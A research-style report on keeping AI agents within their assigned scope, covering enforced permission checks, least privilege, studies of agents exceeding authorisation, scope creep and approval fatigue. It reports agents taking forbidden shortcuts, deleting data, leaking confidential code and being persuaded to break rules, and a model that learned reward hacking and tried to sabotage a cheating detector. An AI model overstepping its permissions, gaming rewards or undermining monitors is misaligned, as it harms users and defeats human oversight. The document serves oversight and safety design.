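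Today's refund agents do not get this benefit, because their operators start with a model already trained by reinforcement learning in many different environments. A few rounds of training on refunds would probably not remove a habit the model had learned across thousands of those environments. To get the benefit, a developer would have to limit the variety of the whole training process, and the model would lose many of the transferable skills that make general-purpose models attractive.

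Betley's result also suggests that a shortcut may not stay where the model learned it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a similar effect in reinforcement learning. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned in other ways. In one test, it tried 12% of the time to sabotage a tool for detecting such cheating. Anthropic largely prevented the spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. The model still cheated on them, but it no longer seemed to generalize from this to how it should behave elsewhere.

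Narrow training may thus keep a model from developing motives that need varied training, but it carries a known risk that a bad lesson from one task will spread to others. A developer can reduce this risk by checking what behavior the training examples reward and by testing the model on tasks far from its job.

### Specialised systems and general models

Even a perfectly confined model is of little use if a general one does the same job much better. Michaud and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most competent AI systems in any field were general, and that developers who do build a model for one field usually fine-tune a general one. This fairly describes most work with text, but fields differ, and some have changed very quickly.

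Specialised systems briefly had a clear lead in mathematics. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve one. A year later, an experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI and a version of Google's Gemini each scored 35 points, working in ordinary language and within the students' time limit of four and a half hours per session. The Gemini model was not built only for proofs, though Google had given it extra training in mathematics.

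General models have since gone far beyond school competitions, as OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow shows. Specialised software is still important in mathematics, mainly for checking results. The programming language Lean, for example, has a small core program whose only function is to verify each step of a formal proof, so mathematicians can confirm a result without trusting the general model that found it.

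Biology has changed less. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. It learned from known protein structures and from the sequences of related proteins, which contain information that ordinary text mostly lacks. This may be why language models have been slower to replace narrow models in predicting protein structures than in mathematics, where people write down their reasoning in words and symbols.

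General models are now entering this field too. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, OpenAI described how its GPT-6 models design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*. But specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the result partly reflects their abilities. Designing a protein that binds is also a different task from predicting a protein's shape, so the result does not show that GPT-6 could replace AlphaFold.

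Robotics gives an idea of how well a general model does at a job far from its usual material. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, also from November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. That is impressive for a model not built to control robots, but not reliable enough for most physical work. The test compared language models with each other, so it does not measure how far they are behind a purpose-built controller.

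Specialised models also keep an advantage in simple tasks that must be repeated an enormous number of times. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model with 70 billion parameters to write the word list for their filter, but they used a small classifier to read millions of flagged documents. A large model could have read them too, at far greater expense. The shop might likewise use a small classifier to sort messages into refunds, deliveries and complaints, and there is very little a hostile customer could make such a model do.

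These examples suggest that specialised models will last longest where the data are unlike text or where cost matters more than judgement. A refund agent reads letters and makes decisions about them, so its job has neither feature. In the protein experiments, the specialised models were tools for a general model, which selected what to try next. A laboratory can fairly easily confine a model that only predicts shapes, but the general model directing it keeps all its other abilities, which the laboratory has to limit from outside.

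## Experiments on keeping agents within their assigned task

An operator can limit an agent from outside with instructions, which only make a forbidden action less likely, or with software that blocks the action. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that agents often break limits that exist only in their instructions, even when nobody is trying to trick them.

### How an enforced check works

A language model can't move money by itself. It writes a request and ordinary software carries it out, so an operator can put a check in between. Suppose a customer wants $80 back for a damaged jacket:

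1. The agent proposes an action in a fixed format, giving the name of the refund tool, the order number and the amount.
2. A separate program receives the proposal before the payment system does.
3. The program looks up the facts that the shop's written rules depend on, such as who placed the order, what they paid and when the jacket arrived.
4. It compares the proposal with each rule. The amount must not exceed $100, the order must belong to the logged-in customer, and the jacket must have arrived in the past 30 days.
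5. If the proposal passes every rule, the payment system pays. If it breaks one, no money moves, and the program sends the agent a message naming the rule. The agent can then correct the amount or pass the case to staff.

When the rule is only an instruction, the model reads it along with the customer's messages, and its decision goes straight to the payment system. The checking program ignores the agent's reasons, so a persuasive story can't change the rule it applies. But every way of moving the shop's money has to go through the check, and the facts it uses have to come from a source the agent can't alter. If the agent fills in the customer's name itself, a customer who deceives the agent may get past the check as well.

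### Which policies can become rules

In a study of domain-specific agents, Hong and colleagues measured how much of a policy such checks, which they call symbolic guardrails, can cover. The alternative is a neural guardrail, a second language model that judges whether an action looks safe. It makes violations rarer, but it can be wrong too.

A review of 80 public tests of agents' security and safety found that 61% gave the agent no safety rules and another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only five tests had general rules precise enough to check, and all five were for domain-specific agents.

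The researchers then studied the policies of three agents: an airline's customer service agent, a voice assistant in a car, and an assistant for medical records. The airline and car policies came from existing tests. Language models wrote most of the medical policy, so it may differ from what a hospital would require. Together the policies contained 126 relevant requirements, and the researchers judged that software could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. The share was highest for the car (17 of 18) and lowest for medical records (34 of 57).

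Of the 93 rules, 88 were simple and required the software only to compare a tool's inputs with a database, insist on a fixed format, make the user confirm, or show a prewritten message. The other five required it to track the order of actions or the source of a piece of information.

The other 33 requirements concerned the agent's tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, so someone has to decide whether "this delay cost me a night in a hotel" counts as asking. Software could check a stricter rule that unlocks the compensation tool only when a customer replies with the single word "compensation", but many customers with a good claim would never type it.

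Finally, Hong and colleagues gave the agents the whole policy in their instructions and ran them with and without the checks. The violations in the table are of rules that software could have enforced.

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, instructions only | Tasks completed, instructions only | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
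| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, violations of these rules necessarily fell to zero, since the software rejects every action that would break one. The more informative result is that the agents completed at least as many tasks as without the checks. The gains for the car and the medical records are unlikely to be chance, but those for the airline could be, because that test had only 50 tasks. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped, because an agent that would otherwise have finished with a wrong action learned why the software had rejected that action and tried something else.

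Both models are now old, and newer ones may break fewer rules. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut violations in the airline tasks by more than half. But users can raise the rate again. Without the checks, the medical agent broke a rule in 62% of 50 tasks when simulated users tried to talk it into doing so.

### A limit on each action and on the total

A refund agent with a cap of $100 per refund can still pay out $100,000 in 1,000 refunds, and every one of them would pass the check. This could happen because the agent repeats a mistake, or because a fraudster finds a message that works and keeps sending it. The shop therefore also needs a limit on the total. If the agent has already refunded S dollars today and proposes a refund of r dollars, the program should pay only if

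r ≤ 100 and S + r ≤ 5,000.

The agent can then pay out at most $5,000 a day. The program has to add r to the total before it pays, because otherwise two refunds proposed at the same moment could both be checked against the old total and approved. If the shop runs several copies of the agent, they need to share one total.

The daily limit also has a drawback. If the shop sends out a faulty batch of coats, genuine claims could use up the $5,000 by noon, and staff would have to handle the rest. A higher limit avoids this but lets more improper refunds go unnoticed. If genuine refunds come to $3,000 a day, a $5,000 limit leaves room for $2,000 of improper ones, or $730,000 over a year. Adding limits for each customer and each order would reduce that amount. For instance, a rule that refunds on an order can't exceed what the customer paid would stop the agent from refunding the same jacket twice.

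### What least privilege costs

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege not only to the choice of tools but also to the details of each call (such as the recipient or amount), how much data a tool returns, and what authority an agent passes to another. The paper recommends measuring the actions a design wrongly refuses and the burden it places on users, as well as the attacks it prevents.

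In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured some of these drawbacks. Noyan trained a small classifier to read each task description before work starts and predict which of 15 permissions the task needs, whereas many companies give an agent every permission its role might require. The test used 100 tasks from a fictional company with six departments and gave more weight to the more dangerous permissions.

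Restricting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted total, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. But the classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model used in place of the classifier, did so in only 11% of tasks but granted unnecessary permissions more often. Neither model met the standard Noyan had set beforehand, that a system ready for use should withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks.

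The experiment measured permissions rather than behaviour, because no agent carried out the tasks. The 84.4% includes necessary permissions that the classifier wrongly removed. At an error rate of 21%, a company with 200 tasks a day would have 42 that fail or need someone to grant an extra permission. The people granting these permissions may not check the requests closely. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, though most of those approvals may have been correct.

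Narrower tools caused a smaller drop in completed tasks in Hong and colleagues' medical test. The researchers replaced two generic tools, which let the agent write its own requests to the records system, with eight specific tools, one for each kind of request. Violations fell from 39% of tasks to 23%, and completed tasks fell from 64% to 59%. Adding the checks then raised completion to 67%, so the agent with the tightest limits also completed the most tasks.

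### How often agents exceed an assignment

How often agents go beyond their assigned task depends heavily on the test. Three experiments in 2026 tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, with very different results.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 544 tasks with six tools each. Any of the six could do the job, but three had far more power than it needed. Sonnet used a powerful tool too early in fewer than 10% of tasks. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) set 500 harmless programming tasks and counted actions that the user had not authorised. A typical one was deleting the only copy of some passwords while tidying a folder. Sonnet's rate of unauthorised actions ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on the software that ran it.

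In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), Cao, Zeng and colleagues report an overstepping rate of 57%. Each of their 648 tasks had a permitted but laborious solution and a tempting, forbidden shortcut. For example, an agent that had all the details it needed to draft an email might search a manager's mailbox for more. Cao and colleagues kept a task only if trial agents took a forbidden shortcut in at least two of eight runs. They call the result a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. In 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run completed the task without overstepping, so the agents usually did have a choice.

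Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which real agents had exceeded their instructions. In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix, but also posts the user's confidential code in a reply. Four models from 2026 exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Some tasks contained hidden malicious instructions, but these don't explain the rate. In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the source of pressure to overstep, agents did so in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under a malicious instruction. Because the tasks come from known failures, the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

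The experiments disagree on whether more capable models overstep more, so an operator can't count on a better model to solve the problem. In Cao and colleagues' test, the models that completed more than 90% of tasks overstepped in 43–61% of runs. The model with the lowest rate, 3%, completed only 27% of tasks, and an agent that does little has few chances to overstep. In Yang and colleagues' test, two small models had the highest rates, while strong ones such as GPT-5.2 stayed below 10%. Zhang, Li and colleagues found no correlation between completing tasks and staying within authority. One possible explanation is that a capable model easily identifies an administrator's tool as excessive but treats extra background reading as part of doing a good job.

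### What raises and lowers the rate

**Pressure to finish.** Yang and colleagues made the first call to each ordinary tool fail with a temporary error, though a second call would have worked. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Similarly, the refund agent might use an administrator's account because the normal refund tool has timed out. *ScopeBench* (2026) covers a harder case, in which agents testing the security of computer systems can reach their goal only by crossing a boundary the client has set. Depending on the model, agents crossed it in an estimated 13–66% of runs.

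**Unclear instructions.** *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same requests at three levels of precision, from precise to vague, and compared the tools they called with the minimum each request required. Agents kept almost exactly to the minimum for precise requests, but called about 2.7 times as many tools as necessary for vague ones. The excess includes some help that people would welcome, but when annotators judged 340 of the extra calls, they considered 71% unwanted and 12% wanted.

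The researchers explain the pattern with a simple model. Let θ be the probability that a request needs a particular tool, c₁ the cost of calling a tool unnecessarily, and c₂ the cost of leaving out one that the request needs. Calling the tool has an expected cost of (1 − θ)c₁ and leaving it out has an expected cost of θc₂, so it is better to call it whenever

θ > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

If an incomplete answer is nine times as bad as a needless look-up, the agent should call every tool with more than a 10% chance of being useful. Few tools exceed that threshold for "When did order 5512 ship?", but many do for "sort out my order". This model fits the pattern but doesn't show that agents calculate anything like this internally.

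Stating an agent's limits also helps, though the size of the effect varies. Qu and colleagues ran 76 programming tasks with and without a passage explaining what the user had authorised. Removing the passage raised the rate of overstepping from 0% to 17.1% for one model and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6. In a broader set of tasks, where other features also varied, the effect for one model was only 2.6 percentage points.

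**Spare permissions.** In Zhang, Wan and colleagues' experiment, agents made more unnecessary calls as the number of available tools grew from 4 to 24, after which the rate levelled off. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt almost eliminated unnecessary calls without reducing the share of necessary ones, but only if the list was exact. When the researchers added spare tools, unnecessary calls rose roughly in proportion. An instruction can therefore work very well if someone knows exactly what the task requires, but Noyan's classifier often got this wrong.

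Some other measures reduce overstepping without strictly preventing it. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' experiment, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The agents chose when to ask, so part of the difference may reflect more cautious agents or easier situations. The software around the model may have a larger effect. In Qu and colleagues' test, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped least often (1.1%) in OpenHands, a program that stops to ask before continuing, and most often (27.7%) in Claude Code with the permission checks switched off. Across the models tested, OpenHands completed slightly more tasks than Claude Code, although the researchers left out OpenHands runs that timed out.

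Labelling tools also helps. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) repeated Yang and colleagues' test with a note on each tool stating how powerful it was. The notes alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. When the researchers also told agents to prefer the least powerful option, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1% in the best case. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) trained an agent to use less authority, which cut excessive uses by 7 percentage points. The paper presents such training as an addition to permission checks and sandboxes.

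More reasoning made no difference on average in Zhang, Li and colleagues' experiments. Agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs with little reasoning and 19.1% of runs with a lot. Agents can even use reasoning to excuse unnecessary actions. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues asked agents to justify each planned call, the agents called slightly more tools that they didn't need. Having them also delete the calls they couldn't justify reduced the unnecessary calls, but they then made only 89% of the necessary ones instead of 94%.

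Tighter control of an agent's steps can also stop it from doing its job. Cao and colleagues tried software that makes an agent plan its work before acting. One model's rate of overstepping fell from 61% to 8%, but in the runs where it stayed within its limits, its success rate fell from 94% to 23%. Hong and colleagues' checks avoided this problem because they blocked only forbidden actions and left the agent free to find another way.

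### Where rules work best and what they miss

Narrow agents are easier to check because someone can list what they do. The refund agent moves money through one tool, so a rule on that tool covers every refund. A general agent with a web browser could spend money through any site's checkout page, so software that limits its spending would have to recognise all of those pages. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) also points out that a general agent's developer doesn't know its task in advance and so can't write its policy, which leaves only the user, who may know little about security. Vardanyan (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Building Browser Agents* after running a browser agent for a year, and recommended specialised tools with limits in code. Vardanyan founded the company that makes the agent, so this is a practitioner's view rather than independent evidence.

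Rules can limit the damage from an agent's bad decisions, but even a complete set cannot prevent harmful use of permitted actions. If a customer falsely claims that a $90 jacket never arrived, the refund passes every check on the amount, the order and the date. The agent can also mislead customers about their rights using only its permission to send replies. A stricter rule could require a courier's report before any refund, but it would also delay refunds to honest customers.

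Rules are also hard to write when nobody knows the proper scope until work begins. *Trident* (2026) considers an agent that must pay someone whose name appears only in an email. Permission to pay anyone would be too broad, but the operator can't name the payee in advance. The paper proposes a library of policy templates that fix the form of a permission before the agent reads the email and leave details such as the payee to be filled in afterwards. A separate model selects a template and may narrow it, but can't widen it or write a new one. This keeps the agent from making other kinds of payment, though the templates provide no way to distinguish a genuine invoice from a forged one.

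Research and troubleshooting are even harder to limit, because even the kind of access they need may change during the task. An agent investigating a slow website might start with the server's logs, then need the customer database, and finally the hosting company's control panel. Its operator has to either grant all this access at the start, which gives up most of the benefit of least privilege, or have someone approve each extension as it comes up. Enforced limits therefore work best for routine jobs such as refunds, and are much harder to set for the open-ended research that many people want from advanced AI.

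## How the scope of deployed software agents changes

An experimenter fixes an agent's task and permissions before a test begins, but people who use an agent at work can change both at any time. They usually have a sensible reason, such as a job that the agent couldn't finish without one more permission. Scope creep is the gradual widening of an agent's tasks, permissions or independence without a fresh decision that the wider scope is safe. The online clothes shop would be widening its refund agent's scope deliberately if it raised the agent's cap from $100 to $200 after checking six months of refunds. It would be scope creep if the shop raised the cap on a busy Friday and forgot to lower it again.

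### How narrow agents are in practice

Most deployed agents work in short runs. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of teams reported that their agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, while agents still at the research stage took considerably more. This suggests that teams shorten the runs once real users depend on the results. In interviews, teams said they limit the steps because the problems are hard, the agent's plans are unpredictable and long runs cause delays.

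The teams also limit what their agents can access. One agent, which helps engineers deal with outages, can write bug reports but cannot change the live system. Another has the same permissions as the person using it. Only one of the 20 teams interviewed lets its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox. Many teams start with their own employees as users, because mistakes do less harm and experts are at hand to catch them.

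The survey has two weaknesses as a measure of scope. A step can be anything from looking up an order to running a long program, so ten steps may be very little work or a great deal. Each team also described its own agent, and only once, in 2025, so the survey can't show whether the same teams allow longer runs now.

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) asked more directly about restrictions. They interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom had worked on reducing an agent's risks. The table shows how many described each kind of limit.

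| What the developers limited | Number out of 35 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to adapt | 15 | The agent follows a predefined workflow. |
| Access to data and tools | 9 | The agent can retrieve only the data its user is allowed to see. |
| Choice and use of tools | 8 | Each tool has one specific purpose. |
| Freedom to act without approval | 7 | The agent asks before it deletes a policy. |
| Difficulty of its goals | 5 | The agent gets only easier problems. |

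These numbers probably understate how common the limits are. The researchers asked each developer to pick one risk and describe the measures against it, so a developer whose agent needs approval for every payment might not have mentioned that when discussing data leaks. But all 35 worked for one large company and had experience with risk, so they may be more careful than most developers.

The interviews also show why developers might loosen a limit later. Twelve described a trade-off between reducing risk and maintaining the agent's performance, 22 mentioned engineering costs, and nine mentioned time pressure. One said of the agent's tools, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Scope can also shrink. Another developer replaced a keyword search with an agent that writes its own queries, found that the results were harder to reproduce, and now has the agent follow a predefined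 workflow.

Customers can find little public information about an agent's limits before relying on it. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on the safeguards of 30 widely used agents and found none for 135 of 240 entries about safety. Companies documented a sandbox or similar isolation for nine agents, and a way to pause or stop the agent for 20. Four agents that can run on their own had no documented way to stop them. The researchers did not test the agents, and companies may have safeguards they don't describe in public, so the findings don't show how many agents lack limits.

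### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on how people's use of an agent changes. It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time required users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions.

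The longest unattended runs also grew longer. Anthropic measured how long the agent worked each time before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stayed near 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that new users and a return to ordinary work after the holidays may explain the decline.

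Running time is a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model can do the same work in less time. Another indication is that interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Records from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models show less human involvement in harder work. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic treats these figures as upper estimates because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. One likely reason for the difference is that few people will approve 300 steps one at a time.

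Anthropic sells these products, and outsiders cannot check its records, so its findings are a starting point for independent research. Its comparison of new and experienced users also doesn't show that experience changes behaviour, because people who reach 750 sessions are unusually keen and some may have preferred automatic approval from the start. To show a change, Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time.

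### Approval becomes routine

A person who has approved 200 harmless actions has little reason to read the next one closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests.

Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. Anthropic tested attention more directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replacing the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

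The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files, because mistakes in the test environment had no consequences for them. The fall from 17% to 5% could also be partly because people who click quickly see more requests and so were more likely to reach 50. Still, a reviewer who misses six out of seven obviously dangerous commands gives very little protection.

Users approve plans for whole tasks less readily, rejecting 39% of them. Plans come up less often than single commands, and their consequences are easier to understand. The shop might therefore get more from its staff by having them review a proposed change to the refund rules than approve every refund.

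Anthropic responded by letting software approve most actions. Since August 2026, new sessions on most of its individual and team plans have by default used a separate model that blocks actions it classifies as risky. This model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. At business customers, users of the setting also completed about 25% more code changes, though keener users may have adopted it first. Gwern expects gains of this kind to push people out of the process.

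This change gave the agent more independence for many people at once. It doesn't fit the definition of scope creep, because Anthropic decided to make it and published its tests. But it moved control over the agent's independence from the user, who knows what is on the computer, to a company that knows how the agent behaves across many computers.

### Permissions accumulate

People have a reason to add permissions to an agent but little reason to remove them, because a missing permission stops the agent's work and gets noticed, while an unneeded one causes no visible problem. If the shop grants its agent one extra permission a month for a temporary job and never withdraws any, after two years the agent has 24 permissions for jobs that are over. In Zhang, Wan and colleagues' experiment, agents with tools they didn't need made more unnecessary tool calls.

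Anthropic's figures fit this pattern. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are much broader than they look. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to someone. A quarter of sessions began with all permission checks switched off, the setting in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped most often in Qu and colleagues' tests.

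These figures count the rules people created but do not show how many of those rules they later removed or still needed, so the figures are only partial evidence that unused permissions pile up. While Anthropic's automated review is on, it also ignores the broadest rules, which withdraws some of the permissions users had granted. Those rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another setting.

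Restrictions can accumulate too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. One developer keeps adding to a list of things the agent must never delete. Some spent a lot of time on such settings, while another had barely touched them and used the default. Developers chose restrictions based on failures they had experienced or could imagine, so a permission that has never caused trouble is likely to stay.

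### A tool is put to new tasks

An agent's scope can also widen without any change in its settings, because people find new uses for it. Anthropic sells Claude Code for programming, but Staufer and colleagues classed it as a general-purpose agent. It can write and run programs, and those programs can sort invoices or rename photographs as well as test software. Permission to run code was reasonable for a programmer's tool, but it carries different risks when an accountant uses the same tool on clients' records.

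The users are also changing. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, partly to find out whether people without formal coding experience can direct the agent through complex technical work. These users may be less able to tell what a command will do before they approve it.

Companies can use safety evidence from one kind of work to justify giving agents more freedom in another. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most of its Claude apps, not only in Claude Code. It said it had used its findings to strengthen the review in all its products, but the results it published were all from Claude Code. Programming is unusually easy to supervise, because people can run a program to see whether it works and undo most changes. A lawyer checking an agent's summary of a contract may have to read the whole contract.

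We can only guess how often agents drift into unsuitable tasks. Programming accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample from customers' agents, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The sample shows where people used agents in early 2026, but not which agents had moved from one field to another. Drift could plausibly begin with a prototype. Dhanorkar and colleagues spoke to a developer who was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration whose design didn't matter. If the demonstration works, a company may put it into service with its original permissions.

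### A better model behind old permissions

Suppose that in early 2025 the shop let an agent edit its website's code and run tests, so that it could fix display errors. The model it used then could repair a broken size chart. If the shop later selected a newer model from a menu and left the permissions unchanged, the agent might be able to rebuild the checkout, change how the site applies discounts, and rewrite the tests that would have revealed a mistake.

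The same permissions let an agent do more when its model can carry out longer plans, and small improvements in the reliability of each step greatly increase the length of plan it can complete. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and errors are independent, it has about a 50% chance of completing 23 steps in a row. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693. The agent may still be at the same level on Feng and colleagues' scale of autonomy, because the scale is based on the user's role, which hasn't changed.

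METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long the tasks are that models can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The researchers estimate it by fitting a curve of this form:

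P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, measured by how long the tasks would take a person, though a model may finish much sooner. METR later put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure cited in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR researcher David Rein. By November 2026, METR put public models at up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also report that such abilities are becoming harder to measure.

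The March 2025 and November 2026 figures are not strictly comparable, because METR changed the tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so they could not measure a horizon of 27 hours well. The newer tasks are much longer and more open-ended. For some, no person succeeded, so METR had to estimate how long a person would need.

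*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon of 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, though even 12 hours would be a large increase from one hour.

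Models may gain less in ordinary work than on METR's tasks, which have no real consequences and involve no other people. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's results with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times the length found at OpenAI and 41 times the length found at Google. Models are also weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The danger from old permissions has therefore probably grown fastest in work that a computer can check, such as programming.

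Operators sometimes replace a model without thinking much about permissions. HubSpot's platform for business agents chooses the model automatically, as Staufer and colleagues note, so a customer may get a more capable one without asking for it. One developer whom Lee and colleagues interviewed worried less about faulty tool calls, partly because agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models". That may be a good reason to expect fewer mistakes, but it isn't evidence about what a more capable agent could do with its access.

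Other operators are slow to upgrade. Pan and colleagues found teams that kept old models running because new ones broke their agents' workflows. Claude Code's longest runs also grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that people were partly catching up with what existing models could already do. Nobody has measured how often upgrading a model without changing its permissions leads an agent to do something its operator would have refused to allow. There is good evidence that the same permissions let an agent do more with a new model, but harm from this in practice is still conjecture.

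Upgrading an agent's model can widen its scope even when its permissions stay the same. If the refund agent can pay out at most $5,000 a day, a better model does not raise that limit, but it may be able to do more with permission to edit the website or run code. An operator who wants to keep an agent's scope the same therefore needs to limit the size of its effects as well as the kinds of action it can take.

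### Has the agent earned its autonomy?

People may be giving agents more freedom because the agents have proved reliable, just as new employees get more responsibility and less supervision over time. In Anthropic's data, experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. Only 0.8% of the actions by customers' agents appeared irreversible, so most mistakes could be corrected, but that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of roughly a million.

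Some developers check an agent's work more carefully when the stakes are higher. One developer in a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues reported reading and approving every line of serious software. Developers also divided work into small pieces that were easy to test, and spent more effort checking the finished result than watching the agent. A person who lets an agent work alone for half an hour can still keep control by reviewing the result carefully.

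The interruptions are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a run contains ten actions. A new user who rejects 3% of requests and interrupts 5% of runs will object about 35 times in 1,000 actions. An experienced user who approves everything automatically and interrupts 9% of runs will object only 9 times, despite interrupting nearly twice as often. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

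Users interrupted the agent to supply missing technical information or a correction in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Much of this is ordinary collaboration and has little to do with keeping the agent within its permissions. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted. Some noticed trouble only because a run was taking unusually long. Seventeen interviews from 2025 can't show what most users do, but they are a good reason not to assume that users who rely on automatic approval are actively monitoring the agent.

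Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This suggests that having fewer human approvals doesn't necessarily lead to more harm. But a model graded the sessions, and people may have chosen manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

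Better data could distinguish earned trust from habit, because they predict different behaviour.

| What researchers could measure | If people widen scope on evidence | If scope widens by habit |
|---|---|---|
| Planted dangerous actions in users' own work | Experienced users catch at least as many as new users. | Experienced users catch fewer. |
| Permissions after a serious mistake | Users withdraw some or check more closely. | Permissions stay the same. |
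| Autonomy in different kinds of task | It grows where the agent has done well and stays low elsewhere. | It grows everywhere at once. |
| Permissions the agent no longer uses | Users remove them. | The list keeps growing. |
| Permissions after a change of model | Operators test the new model and review its access. | The old permissions carry over. |

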